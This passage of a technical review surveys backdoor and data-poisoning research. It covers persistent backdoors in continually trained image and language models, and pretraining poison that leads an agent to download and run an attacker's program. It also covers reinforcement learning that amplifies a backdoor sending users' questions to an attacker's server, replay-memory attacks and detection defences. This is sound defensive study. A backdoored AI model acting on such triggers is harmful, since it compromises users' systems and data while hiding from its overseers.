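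The encoder affects detection too. When Huang and colleagues tested a ViT-B/16, the k-distance beat SLOF on the attack whose trigger was a blended-in picture, which suggests that the poisoned images were in a sparse region where their neighbours also had few close neighbours. SLOF did better when the attack had several targets, which suggests that some poisoned images were in more crowded regions but still stood out locally. These interpretations follow from how the two scores work, but they don't explain why a ViT arranges the images differently from a ResNet.

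Different triggers also make an encoder sensitive to different changes. In *GARD* (2026), researchers altered images without knowing the trigger and measured which of 1,000 ImageNet classes gained the most probability. For the BadVision attack, the attacker's target ranked first when they altered the whole image, but 218th when they altered one small area. For BadCLIP, a patch in the centre was enough to expose the target, although the real trigger was smaller and in a corner. A test that makes only one kind of change can therefore miss a backdoor that another kind would reveal.

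### Rare but innocent images

An image can be isolated for harmless reasons. The birthday-cake picture that Huang and colleagues found appears 798 times in Conceptual Captions, and its copies form a very tight group in the full dataset. But a random batch of 2,048 images contains fewer than one copy on average, so the picture looks isolated there, just as a rare poisoned image does.

A single unusual photograph would be isolated in both a small batch and the full dataset, so comparing the two might help to separate repeated patterns from one-off oddities. The comparison would not show whether someone had planted the pattern, and neither result would justify deleting an image without looking at it.

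In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that a trigger works like any other feature that predicts a class, so no detector can distinguish triggers from natural features without assumptions about the data or the attack. In one experiment, they pasted hats onto cat pictures in ImageNet and kept the correct labels. The resulting classifier tended to label test pictures from other classes "cat" when they added a hat. They also found that adding a tennis ball to a picture could make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball", although nobody had tampered with the training data.

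Their own method assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define strength as

$$s(k)=g(k+1)-g(k)$$

where g(k) is the model's average output on examples with the feature when k other such examples are in the training data. A strong feature is one for which an extra example makes a large difference. To illustrate this for a red square on CIFAR-10, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data. Their actual detector uses a cheaper approximation, but it is designed for supervised learning. The assumption also has a limit that they accept: if a natural feature is stronger than the trigger, the method will flag the natural feature first.

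### Choosing a detector

A defender should choose a detector that suits the data and check that its assumption about the embeddings holds. Filters that look for separate clusters suit labelled data better than image-only contrastive learning. For captioned web data, an outlier score is a better starting point. Running it with several batch and neighbourhood sizes would show whether the result depends on how many poisoned samples are compared at once. The defender should add a second method for clean-label poison, which weakens both outlier scores and image-caption comparisons.

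The second method should depend on something other than the suspect encoder's own geometry. One option is to compare the encoder with trusted ones, as in *The Platonic Defense*. Chen and colleagues found that trained encoders of several kinds agreed substantially, but untrained networks with the same designs showed almost no agreement, so the agreement comes from learning rather than architecture.

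Repairing the model can also make up for an incomplete filter. The stricter setting of Li and colleagues' density filter left an attack success rate of 44%. They then removed the parts of the retrained network that were unusually sensitive to changes in the input, which they identified from the weights alone, without any data. This reduced the attack success rate to 12.6% and clean accuracy from 81.8% to about 79.6%.

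## Does a backdoor survive when the model learns new tasks?

Ordinary backdoors usually weaken as a model learns new tasks, but attackers can build backdoors that last. Some later training strengthens a backdoor even without new poisoned data.

Guo and colleagues planted three existing backdoors in a ResNet-18 while it learned the first of five tasks. The backdoors were BadNets, one whose trigger varies from picture to picture, and a clean-label one. The model used LwF to limit forgetting as it learned the tasks, which came from Split CIFAR-10, a version of CIFAR-10 that divides the ten classes into pairs. In one example, the trigger at first made the model label a dog as a cat, but after two or three more tasks the model labeled it a dog again. Heat maps showed that the region with the most influence on the label had shifted from the trigger to the dog's face.

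The attacks still often worked, though, with success rates averaging 73% to 75% over the five tasks. Even if the attack with the 75% average had succeeded every time when tested after the first task, it would still have averaged about 69% over the other four. Guo and colleagues conclude that existing backdoors do not persist, but these averages suggest a gradual decline.

### Why later training weakens a backdoor

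Learning new tasks can erase a backdoor the same way it erases ordinary knowledge, by changing the weights that store it. If none of the new data contains the trigger, forgetting the backdoor does not increase the loss.

How far the weights move depends on the continual learning algorithm. Guo and colleagues measured this in a small network with three hidden layers, trained on Split MNIST. By their measure, the average change between tasks was 3.93 for EWC, which protects earlier tasks by penalizing weight changes, and 9.52 for A-GEM, which uses stored samples instead. The measure adds up changes across many neurons, so the values mean little outside this comparison.

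Some neurons also change less than others. In a ResNet-18 trained on Split CIFAR-10 with A-GEM, Guo and colleagues selected 200 neurons that were important for the first task, using the same Fisher information as EWC, and another 200 at random. Over the next four tasks, the important neurons changed by 0.05 on average and the random ones by 0.36. An appendix gives 0.30 and 0.90 for what appears to be the same experiment, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but the important neurons changed less in both sets of figures.

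Guo and colleagues suggest that important neurons stay stable because different tasks rely on different neurons. To test this, they measured overlap as the number of neurons two tasks share divided by the number that at least one of them uses. The largest overlap between any two tasks was 6.4%. This figure is hard to interpret without a baseline, because two tasks that each used a random 12% of the neurons would overlap by about the same amount.

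Guo and colleagues tested this more directly by comparing backdoors embedded in stable neurons with those embedded in random ones. The loss on triggered pictures stayed low through all five tasks with stable neurons, but rose sharply from the second task onwards with random neurons. They repeated the test with 20 random seeds, so the difference is unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

### Backdoors designed to last

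Guo and colleagues developed two persistent attacks. In one, the blind task backdoor, the attacker tampers with the public code that computes the loss. During training, the altered code adds the trigger to some samples and changes the loss so that the model learns the attacker's answer for them. It also limits how much each new task can raise the loss on earlier tasks, which helps preserve the backdoor.

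The victim runs the same tampered code for every task, so the later training is not clean. The blind attack therefore tests whether tampered code can maintain a backdoor, not whether a backdoor can survive without the attacker's help.

The latent task backdoor is a better test of survival, because the attacker controls the training of only one task. The attacker can't observe which neurons will stay stable later, so they use neurons that are important for the current task. Guo and colleagues found that these were often the stable ones. An algorithm such as EWC is designed to protect important weights, so it may protect the backdoor along with the task.

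They tested both attacks with six continual learning algorithms, two networks and three datasets, using a fixed patch as the trigger. The latent attack succeeded at least 90% of the time in most of the 36 combinations. Its lowest success rate was 82%, and the blind attack's lowest was 85%. On average, the latent attack reduced clean accuracy by about 4% to 5%, except with replay algorithms on the smaller network, where accuracy hardly changed.

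Some of these models would have been of little use even without an attack. One replay algorithm, which generates imitation samples of old tasks, had a clean accuracy of 22% to 37% on a series of scrambled-digit tasks. A high attack success rate on such a model is weak evidence of the danger to a working system.

The latent attack worked about equally well against regularisation and replay algorithms. With ResNet-18, its average success rate was 90.8% against regularisation and 89.4% against replay, even though weights tend to change more under replay. However, Guo and colleagues embedded the backdoor in more neurons when they attacked replay algorithms, so these results don't show that the two families are equally vulnerable.

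The latent attack also worked on a text classifier that learned ten tasks. The attack's success rate averaged 93.4% and was lowest, at 85%, after the last task. Designing a backdoor to last can therefore slow its decline without preventing it completely.

Guo and colleagues tried two defences against the latent attack. SentiNet looks for a region of the picture that controls the model's answer, and I-BAU searches for small changes that fool the model, then retrains it to resist them. The attack success rate fell only from 90% to 89.5% with SentiNet and to 88% with I-BAU. But they had adapted the attack to each defence, so the tests don't show how well either defence works against an attacker who did not prepare for it.

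### Systems that learn prompts

Some continual learning systems freeze a large pretrained image encoder and train a pool of prompts, which are small vectors that the encoder processes along with a picture. In L2P, an early system of this kind, each prompt has a key, and the system selects the prompts whose keys are most similar to the picture's embedding. L2P doesn't need a replay memory, so it suits organisations that can't keep their suppliers' data.

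*Attack On Prompt* (Nguyen, Tran and Ho, 2024) considers an attacker who supplies the training pictures for one class. The attacker labels every picture correctly and adds a faint trigger to at most 25 of them. The attacker has no access to the victim's model, its training or the other suppliers' data.

The attacker first designs the trigger on a substitute system that keeps learning new tasks, so the trigger has to work even as the prompts change. The trigger then makes the victim's system select particular prompts, which cause the model to choose the attacker's class.

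Nguyen and colleagues tested the attack on ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. They split the classes into 5, 10 or 20 tasks and placed the attacker's class in the first task. The table shows the attack success rates after the last task.

| System | 5 tasks | 10 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2P | 99.8% | 99.6% | 98.2% |
| DualPrompt | 99.6% | 99.3% | 96.2% |
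| HiDe-Prompt | 98.7% | 94.7% | 93.8% |
| CODA-Prompt | 98.2% | 96.6% | 71.3% |

Clean accuracy changed by about one percentage point at most. CODA-Prompt may have resisted the attack better because it combines all the prompts instead of selecting a few, so prompts learned from clean pictures still influence the answer. An older clean-label attack worked well at first on two other systems but weakened sharply as they learned more tasks.

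Nguyen and colleagues also tested their triggers on clean (unpoisoned) models, because a trigger that fools even those could seem to survive any number of tasks when there is no backdoor to forget. Triggers designed with a standard loss fooled clean models 34% to 97% of the time. With a different loss, this fell to 0%, so the success of those triggers depends on the poisoned pictures.

Neural Cleanse did not flag the backdoored model after one, five or ten tasks, and STRIP could not distinguish it from a clean model. After ordinary fine-tuning on 1,200 clean pictures, the attack still succeeded 97% to 99% of the time. A stronger method, feature shift tuning, restarts the classifier from new weights and pushes it away from the old ones. This reduced the success rate to 0%.

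But feature shift tuning reduced clean accuracy, from about 62% to between 54% and 57%. With only 600 saved pictures, accuracy fell to about 41% in one test. The method also requires pictures from every task, which the owner may not be allowed to keep.

### Fine-tuning a released language model

Users often download a language model and fine-tune it for one task after another. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who plants a backdoor before the model's release and cannot control what users do with it afterward. In the main tests, the trigger makes the model refuse to answer when a user asks whether a text is positive or negative.

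They first fine-tuned the backdoored models on clean data for the same task, as a user might do to remove a suspected backdoor. They then fine-tuned the models on programming and mathematics problems, mixed with clean samples of the original task as replay. The table shows the attack success rates for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

| Attack | At release | After clean data for the same task | After programming and mathematics |
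|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| BadNets with an optimised trigger | 100% | 4% | 17% |
| BadEdit, which changes the weights directly | 53% | 54% | 52% |
| P-Trojan | 100% | 100% | 100% |

P-Trojan is the attack that Cui and colleagues designed to last. It uses a trigger for which learning the attacker's response and learning the clean task change the model in similar directions. A simple approximation shows why this could help. If a small training step lowers the clean loss L_c, the backdoor loss L_b changes by about

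$$\Delta L_b\approx-\eta\,\lVert\nabla L_b\rVert\,\lVert\nabla L_c\rVert\cos\theta$$

Here η is the step size, ∇ marks a gradient (the direction in which a loss rises fastest), and θ is the angle between the two gradients. If cos θ is positive, the step also lowers the backdoor loss, so clean training strengthens the backdoor.

Cui and colleagues measured a cosine of 0.60 for P-Trojan and 0.20 for BadNets. After fine-tuning on clean data for the same task, P-Trojan still worked 100% of the time, while BadNets' success rate fell from 100% to 70%. They attribute the fall to conflicting gradients, but the cosine for BadNets was positive, so by the formula above, clean training should have strengthened it slightly. However, the formula covers only one small step, and they measured the gradients at the last layer's token embeddings instead of across all the weights. Similar gradients may help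 a backdoor last, but they don't fully explain the result.

Measures meant to prevent forgetting can also preserve the backdoor. Cui and colleagues put P-Trojan in the same 1.5-billion-parameter model and compared three ways of training the model on programming and mathematics.

| Training method | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy on the original task | Programming problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
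| Update all weights | 67% | 81% | 46% |
| Update all weights, with replay | 100% | 88% | 46% |
| Freeze part of the model | 100% | 95% | 10% |

The replayed samples did not contain the trigger, so even a clean replay memory can help maintain a backdoor. A poisoned memory is a separate danger. But replay does not preserve every backdoor. BadNets had fallen to 0% before the programming and mathematics stage, and replay did not restore it.

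Cui and colleagues also tried a detector that examines the model's internal activations. It caught 99% of the triggered inputs but wrongly flagged 10% of the clean ones.

### Poison in the pretraining data

A backdoor planted in pretraining must survive all the later stages that turn a language model into a product. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, with poisoned documents making up 0.1% of the text. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that carries out tasks by running commands on a computer.

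In the clean training, the model learned first from example answers, then from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a task. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command that downloads and starts the attacker's program. One trigger was a rare string that the attacker would have to put in something the agent reads. The other was an ordinary kind of file path that could appear in a user's own request.

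The table shows how often the 4-billion-parameter model produced the attacker's command. "Any of 32" is the share of requests for which at least one of 32 attempts produced it.

| Stage just completed | File path, any of 32 | File path, single attempt | Rare string, any of 32 | Rare string, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 30.2% | 3.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Example answers | 92.0% | 48.7% | 13.1% | 2.2% |
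| Answer pairs | 91.3% | 48.3% | 13.8% | 2.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The paper's headline figure of 92.7% is the "any of 32" result, which matters when an attacker gets many chances. The risk in a single attempt was 50.9%. For the rare string, the successes were concentrated on a minority of requests. Only 10.5% of requests produced the command at least once in 32 attempts, compared with the roughly 40% expected if every request had carried the same small risk.

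The backdoor became much more visible after the first clean stage. Hu and colleagues explain that the pretrained model had not yet learned the conversation format used in the test. Someone who tested only the pretrained model would have seriously underestimated the risk.

The last two stages barely weakened the file-path backdoor, but they used only about 9,400 answer pairs and 200 reinforcement learning tasks. Larger training runs might have a different effect.

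Larger models were more vulnerable. With the file path, the single-attempt rate after all training was 0.7% for the smallest model, 10.9% for the middle one and 50.9% for the largest. The rate also varied between training runs, from 1.5% to 25.7% for the middle model. Models trained without poison never produced the command.

The form of the poison also mattered. Documents that stated the link between trigger and command as a fact produced the 92.7% result, while example conversations showing the same behaviour produced only 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training overwrites a learned pattern of responses more easily than a belief. But the figure for example conversations was already only 3.3% right after the first clean stage, so the behaviour may never have carried over to the new format.

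### When clean training strengthens a backdoor

Reinforcement learning can strengthen a hidden behaviour that helps the model earn rewards. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) used poisoned fine-tuning data to teach two language models to send users' questions to the attacker's server. After this fine-tuning, the models did so at most 0.2% of the time.

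Lai and colleagues then trained the models by reinforcement learning with clean data and an unaltered reward. Because the server usually returned correct answers, responses that used it earned higher rewards. The rate at which the models used it rose to between 40% and 98% on the kinds of question used in training, and to between 13% and 30% on other questions. In one run, the model never contacted the server during the first 144 training steps, but did so almost every time by step 300.

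This attack only works if the model has network access during training, the attacker's server stays online and gives better answers than the model can, and the two stages use partly similar data. When Lai and colleagues started with less poison, 600 steps of the same reinforcement learning did not strengthen the backdoor.

The behaviour was also hard to spot in the training records. A language model checked a sample of them and flagged 22 responses, only one of which had contacted the server.

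In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that, even within a single training stage, adding clean, contrasting examples could create a backdoor that the poisoned examples did not create alone.

### How the studies measure persistence

These studies use different measures of persistence, so their headline figures are not directly comparable.

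| Study | What the attacker controls | Later training | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, blind attack | The loss code | Uses the tampered code | Attack success rate across tasks |
| Guo and colleagues, latent attack | One task's training | Clean | Attack success rate across tasks |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Pictures of one class | Clean | Attack success rate averaged over data from all tasks so far |
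| Cui and colleagues | The model before release | Clean | Attack success rate after fine-tuning, divided by the rate at release |
| Hu and colleagues | Some pretraining text | Clean | At least one success in 32 attempts |
| Lai and colleagues | Some fine-tuning data and an outside server | Clean data, with the server still available | Rise in how often the model contacts the server |

Averaging a backdoor's success rate over tasks can hide a decline. If the rate is 100%, 100%, 80%, 60% and 40% after five successive tasks, the average is 76%, but the final 40% is the best estimate of how often the backdoor will work on the current model.

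A backdoor can have high persistence and still be weak, because persistence is a ratio of success rates. BadEdit had a persistence of 98% in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, but its success rate was only 53% at release and 52% at the end.

The ratio also depends on when the first measurement is made. For Hu and colleagues' file-path trigger, the final single-attempt rate was about 13 times the rate after pretraining, but almost the same as the rate after the first clean stage. The first comparison mostly reflects the model learning the conversation format, while the second is closer to what people usually mean by persistence.

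Reporting the attack success rate after each stage, for both the backdoored model and a clean model given the same training, would avoid most of these problems. Readers could then see whether the backdoor faded, stayed the same or grew, and whether the trigger also worked on the clean model.

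## What can poisoned tasks and replay memories do?

Poisoning one task can make a continually trained model worse at the tasks it learned before and after, and poisoning the replay memory can do harm for longer. When a model trains on all its data at once, clean samples of every class limit the damage throughout training. In continual learning, most or all of the clean samples from earlier tasks are gone by the time the poison arrives. Most of these attacks aim to lower accuracy on ordinary inputs, unlike the lasting backdoors in the previous section.

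### False memories

Umer, Dawson and Polikar (2020), in *Targeted Forgetting and False Memory Formation in Continual Learners through Adversarial Backdoor Attacks*, showed that poison in a later task can change a model's answers about an earlier one, an effect they called a false memory. They trained a small network with EWC on five tasks built from handwritten digits. In later tasks, they added a small grey square to 1% of the training images and gave those images false labels. They left the first task's training data clean, but added the square to some of its test images.

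The experiments used Split MNIST and scrambled-digit tasks like those in the original EWC work. The table shows accuracy on the first task after the model had learned all five. The last column can be calculated from the two before it if the images with the square were otherwise no harder to classify than the rest.

| Tasks | Where the poison was | Clean test images | Half the test images with the square | Images with the square |
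|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled digits | All four later tasks | 98.0% | 68.6% | about 39% |
| Scrambled digits | Last task only | 98.1% | 91.4% | about 85% |
| Split MNIST | All four later tasks | 98.6% | 76.1% | about 54% |
| Split MNIST | Last task only | 96.4% | 75.1% | about 54% |

The model had not forgotten the first task, although Umer and colleagues describe the result as forgetting. Its accuracy on clean images stayed within two percentage points of the unpoisoned model's. As with any backdoor, it went wrong only when the trigger was present. The new finding was that poison in one task could affect images from a task the model had already learned.

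On Split MNIST, poisoning only the last task seemed to do slightly more damage than poisoning four tasks. The difference came from the clean images, since the calculated accuracy on images with the square was about 54% either way. This doesn't support Umer and colleagues' suggestion that the model tied the square more strongly to a false label when there were fewer false labels.

### Making a model forget

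An attacker who wants real forgetting has to lower accuracy on clean inputs. One way is to slip mislabelled samples of an old task into a later one. *PACOL* (2023) reports that even a few such samples can cause serious forgetting, and that false labels do much more damage in continual learning than in ordinary training. A likely reason is that the later task contains no correctly labelled samples of the old one to offset them. The paper's main attack needs neither old samples nor false labels, which makes the poison harder to spot.

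Other attacks target generative replay, in which a second network produces imitation samples of old tasks for the model to practise on. *Adversarial Targeted Forgetting in Regularization and Generative Based Continual Learning Models* (2021) extends the trigger attack to two such systems. In 2023, Kang, Shi and Zhang attacked generative replay using only the data of a single task, without access to the model. Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues explain how this attack works in *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025). The attacker adds a pattern that changes how the classifier labels the pictures. The generator fails to reproduce this pattern, so the imitation pictures lack it. The effect resembles that of switched labels, but it appears only when replay begins.

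*BrainWash* (2023) introduced an attack that requires the current task's data and a copy of the trained model, but no data from earlier tasks. The attacker uses the model to recover information about the earlier tasks, then makes small changes to the current data so that training on it makes the model forget them. Sharshar, Kummari and Guizani (2026) note in *Amnesia* that this attack is particularly harmful to elastic weight consolidation (EWC).

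### Damage from a single poisoned task

Pawlak and colleagues studied a weaker attacker, who supplies the data for one task and knows nothing about the model or the other tasks. The attacker could be one of several companies that provide training data. The attacker degrades the task's pictures with an ordinary corruption, such as blur, and leaves the labels correct.

In one version of the attack, the attacker blurs every picture in the task. In the other, the attacker blurs the pictures of only half the classes, so the model can tell the classes apart by blur instead of content. The table shows final accuracy on CIFAR-10, split into five tasks of two classes each, when the attacker poisoned the third task. The model that learned the tasks one at a time used LwF, which stores no old samples.

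| Training | Poison | Earlier tasks | Poisoned task | Later tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data at once | None | 93.4% | 93.6% | 92.4% | 93.1% |
| All data at once | Both classes blurred | 94.1% | 0.1% | 93.1% | 74.9% |
| All data at once | One class blurred | 93.8% | 46.2% | 92.7% | 83.8% |
| One task at a time | None | 62.3% | 50.2% | 63.9% | 60.5% |
| One task at a time | Both classes blurred | 59.1% | 39.9% | 65.4% | 57.8% |
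| One task at a time | One class blurred | 43.8% | 41.9% | 50.2% | 46.0% |

When the model trained on all tasks at once, the damage stayed within the poisoned task. When it trained on one task at a time, blurring one of the poisoned task's two classes lowered accuracy on the other tasks by 14 to 19 percentage points. This did more harm than blurring both classes, even though the attacker tampered with half as many pictures. By the end of training, the model almost never predicted the blurred class and predicted the other class in that task far too often, including for pictures from other tasks.

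The attack also worked with LwF on CIFAR-100, which Pawlak and colleagues split into one task of 50 classes and five tasks of 10 classes each. Overall accuracy fell from 48.8% to 39.1% when they blurred a whole task and to 39.9% when they blurred half its classes. With EWC, accuracy fell only from 33.9% to between 31% and 33%, so the word "devastating" in the paper's title fits LwF better than EWC.

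Stronger protection against forgetting shifted some of the damage from later tasks to earlier ones. When Pawlak and colleagues made the regularisation ten times stronger, the drop in accuracy on earlier tasks grew from 3.1 to 7.1, while the drop on later tasks shrank from 12.6 to 7.4. The drop on earlier tasks may have grown because the model remembered those tasks better and so had more accuracy to lose.

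The attack needs almost complete control of the classes it targets. When it targeted half the classes in a CIFAR-100 task, tampering with 80% of the pictures in those classes did much less harm than tampering with all of them.

### Why ordinary filters miss a poisoned task

Most filters assume that poison makes up a small minority of the data. In the CIFAR-100 experiments, a ten-class task was 10% of the whole training set, or 5,000 pictures. Blurring every picture in one task poisons 10% of the full sequence but 100% of that task. A defender who no longer has the other tasks' data sees only poisoned pictures. A filter that removed the most suspicious tenth of the task would leave 4,500 of them.

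Comparing samples with one another doesn't help much either. In a fully blurred task, only a sharp picture would be an outlier. If the attacker blurs half the classes, each class is still entirely blurred or entirely sharp, so activation clustering would find no class that contains two different groups.

The defender may not notice that an attack has lowered the model's accuracy. Defenders usually test the model on data held out from each new task, and if the task is poisoned, so is the held-out data. Pawlak and colleagues found that accuracy on this poisoned data looked reasonable while accuracy on clean pictures was much worse. The defender also can't know in advance how accurate the model should be on a new task.

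Their own defence checks each task as a whole. The defender saves the model before each task, trains it, and runs the task's pictures through the old and new versions. The defender then measures how far the average activations have moved at each layer and how quickly these differences add up from layer to layer. They tend to add up faster after a poisoned task, so if the rise is steeper than a threshold, the defender restores the saved model and skips the task.

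The defender sets the threshold by training repeatedly on one early task assumed to be clean. The table compares three ways of choosing the threshold from those runs.

| Threshold | Fully blurred tasks caught | Half-blurred tasks caught | Clean tasks wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest value | 80% | 60% | about 2% |
| 90th percentile | 85% | 70% | about 2% |
| 75th percentile | 95% | 80% | about 20% |

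Pawlak and colleagues say that 92% of the test tasks were clean and 8% poisoned, but their results fit 45 clean tasks and 20 poisoned ones. If so, the 2% false-alarm rate comes from a single misflagged task, and the true rate could be quite different. False alarms also do more harm here than in a filter for individual samples, because each one discards a whole task. In class-incremental learning, the model then never learns that task's classes.

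### Corrupting the replay memory

A clean replay memory protects well against a single poisoned task. When Pawlak and colleagues gave the model a memory of 2,000 samples, the attack lowered accuracy only on the poisoned task. They point out that the memory was guaranteed to be clean because the attacker could poison only that task. A real attacker might also poison earlier tasks or tamper with the memory itself.

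*Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (Ariffin, Haris and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when every label in the replay memory is wrong. The model classifies network traffic records as harmless or as one of seven kinds of attack, and it learned these eight classes in four tasks of two classes each. After each task, the attacker changed the label of every stored record to a different class chosen at random.

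The model's accuracy fell from 99.95% with a clean memory to 0.53%, almost the same as the 0.52% it reached with no memory. Increasing the memory from 1% to 10% of the training data made almost no difference. The "1% budget" that the abstract gives for the smallest case is the size of the memory, and the attacker flipped all the labels in it.

Ariffin and colleagues' model probably still recognised the newest attacks and mislabelled nearly everything older. They conclude instead that it put almost everything into a single class and could no longer learn even the newest task. But the last task's two classes make up 0.52% of the test records, so a model that got only those right would have about the accuracy they measured. The macro-F1 they report, a score that counts all eight classes equally, was 21% with the flipped labels, while a model that always gave the same answer could score at most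 12.5%.

This attacker needs permission to rewrite the whole memory after every task, which requires far more access than supplying some training data does. The collapse is also obvious to anyone who checks the model's accuracy. The result shows how much the model depends on its memory, but it is little evidence of what an attacker could do by changing only a few labels. It also comes from one dataset and one random seed.

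An attacker with the same access can also do damage that is harder to notice. In a second test, Ariffin and colleagues altered the timing features of some stored records and labelled those records harmless, so that the model would classify attacks with the same timing as harmless. Overall accuracy stayed above 97%. They estimate an attack success rate of 95% to 100%, but three of their nine estimates came out at an impossible 150% to 220%. Their method compares the errors of the backdoored model with those of a clean one, so it also counts errors that the trigger did not cause. The backdoor clearly had a large effect, but the exact rates are unreliable.

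They recommend protecting the memory against unauthorised changes and rechecking its labels and features from time to time. Both measures would catch flipped labels, but neither would stop an insider who leaves every sample intact and controls only which samples the model replays. Sharshar and colleagues studied this attacker, who tries to increase forgetting while keeping the mix of replayed classes close to normal. On Split CIFAR-10, the attack reduced the final accuracy of a standard replay method from 50.4% to 29.3%.

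### Which attacks can a defender withstand?

Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, ask when a defender can be sure that a model will keep improving in spite of poisoned tasks. They consider methods that, like EWC, penalise changes to the weights. After task t, the weights are

$$w_t=\arg\min_w\Big[L_t(w)+\tfrac12\,(w-w_{t-1})^{\top}H_t\,(w-w_{t-1})\Big]$$

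where L_t is the loss on the task and the matrix H_t sets how firmly training holds each combination of weights in place. The attacker knows the current model and data, and tampers with some tasks to make the model worse. The defender chooses H_t to limit the harm. A defence succeeds if the model's error, compared with the best possible model for all the tasks, shrinks towards zero as the number of tasks T grows.

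The answer depends on three properties of the attack:

- **Frequency.** An attack is infrequent if the number of poisoned tasks, K, stays fixed however long training continues. It is frequent if K grows in proportion to T, so poisoning 1% of all tasks counts as frequent.
- **Size.** An attack is bounded if the average squared size of the changes to a task grows more slowly than T, and unbounded if it grows at least as fast.
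- **Shift.** An attack is shifted if the changes push the data in a consistent direction, and unshifted if they average out to zero.

| Frequency | Size | Shift | Can the defender guarantee success? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Any | Shifted | No |
| Frequent | Unbounded | Unshifted | No |
| Frequent | Bounded | Unshifted | Yes, under further assumptions |
| Infrequent | Any | Either | Yes, under further assumptions |

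An example with a single number shows why a frequent shift defeats the defender. Suppose each task provides one noisy measurement of a true value, and the model moves part of the way towards each measurement. If the true value is 10 and the attacker adds 2 to every measurement, the data look exactly like honest data with a true value of 12. A model that learns from the data will approach 12, and a model that resists this will also fail to learn the true value when it really is 12 and there is no attack.

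Averaging normally removes unshifted noise, because the average of 100 independent measurements has one hundredth of the noise variance of a single measurement. If the attacker increases the variance in proportion to the number of tasks, the two effects cancel and the error never shrinks to zero.

The theorem is narrower than the abstract's claim that "no defense succeeds" in these cases. It shows that methods that follow the update rule above fail on some problems, not all. Its proof also uses an attacker who poisons every task. The theorem does not rule out a defence that uses trusted data from outside the sequence, or show that poisoning one task in 100 must succeed.

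### Task-to-task verification

Against infrequent attacks, Hu and Duan propose checking how far the weights move during each task. A large move is ambiguous on its own. A malicious task may be pulling a good model away, or an honest task may be correcting a model that earlier poison had damaged. Task-to-task verification resolves this by combining the last two moves so that the state of the older model cancels out:

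$$d_t=\big\lVert D_1(w_t-w_{t-1})-D_2(w_{t-1}-w_{t-2})\big\rVert$$

The defender calculates the matrices D₁ and D₂ from H_t and the curvature of the loss on the two tasks.

Suppose again that the model is a single number and that each task moves it halfway to that task's best value, so D₁ is 2 and D₂ is 1. If earlier poison has left the model at 30 and two benign tasks both have a best value of 10, the model moves to 20 and then to 15. The moves are −10 and −5, so the score is 2 × (−5) − (−10) = 0, and the check raises no alarm even though both moves are large. If the second task is instead malicious and has a best value of 30, the model moves from 20 to 25. The score is then 2 × 5 − (−10) = 20, which is the difference between the two tasks' best values.

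In practice, the defender flags a score much higher than the average of recent ones. They can't tell from a high score which of the two tasks was poisoned, so they discard both updates and return to the model from before them.

Hu and Duan prove that this works for linear regression, using a threshold calculated from the noise in the data. With K poisoned tasks out of T, the final error is at most proportional to

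$$\frac{K^2}{\epsilon\,T}$$

where ε is the accepted chance of any false alarm when all the tasks are clean. If K stays fixed, ten times as many tasks make this limit ten times smaller. Twice as many poisoned tasks make it four times larger.

The guarantee holds however large the attacks are, because the defender discards any that push the score above the threshold. Smaller attacks can get through, but their effect shrinks as T grows. The threshold grows in proportion to √T and each task's influence on the final model is proportional to 1/T, so each undetected attack can shift the final model by an amount proportional to 1/√T. Together, K such attacks can shift it by an amount proportional to K/√T, and squaring this gives the K²/T in the formula.

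The proof assumes that every task has the same correct answer, that the tasks together provide enough information to find it, and that the attacker changes only the labels. These conditions differ greatly from those in class-incremental learning, where unpoisoned tasks can have very different optimal weights. For neural networks in general, the cancellation is only approximate.

Hu and Duan also tested the check on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, each divided at random into 100 small tasks, ten of them poisoned. It flagged all ten on both datasets. Random division made detection easier, though, because the honest tasks were very similar and a poisoned one stood out. The CIFAR-100 attack was also crude, adding the same large number to every coordinate of every embedding in a poisoned task. The experiments don't show how well the check would detect a subtler attack, or how often it would reject an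 honest task with new classes. After an alarm, Hu and Duan also discarded only the latest update, although the published algorithm requires discarding both.

Rejecting tasks does not help when the attacker tampers with nearly all of them, because little would remain to learn from. For frequent attacks that are bounded and unshifted, Hu and Duan choose H_t to make the model less sensitive to the changes that would harm it most. They prove that, in a special case of linear regression, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/T when the size of the attacks stays constant. An existing method similar to EWC also achieves this rate, but their method can have a smaller error at each stage.

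The experiments suggest that how much a replay memory helps also depends on how many tasks the attacker poisons. When the attacker poisoned ten of the 100 tasks, iCaRL, a method that stores old samples, did better than EWC because the clean samples kept correcting the model. When the attacker could tamper with every task on CIFAR-100, iCaRL did significantly worse than EWC.

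## What happens when a contrastive model keeps learning?

Contrastive continual learning trains an encoder with a contrastive loss on one task after another. The techniques that keep the encoder from forgetting earlier tasks might also preserve a backdoor, and a paper from February 2026 argues that they would preserve it unusually well. No published work appears to have tested that argument. The closest measurements come from CLIP-style models that researchers backdoored and then trained further on clean data.

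### How contrastive continual learning works

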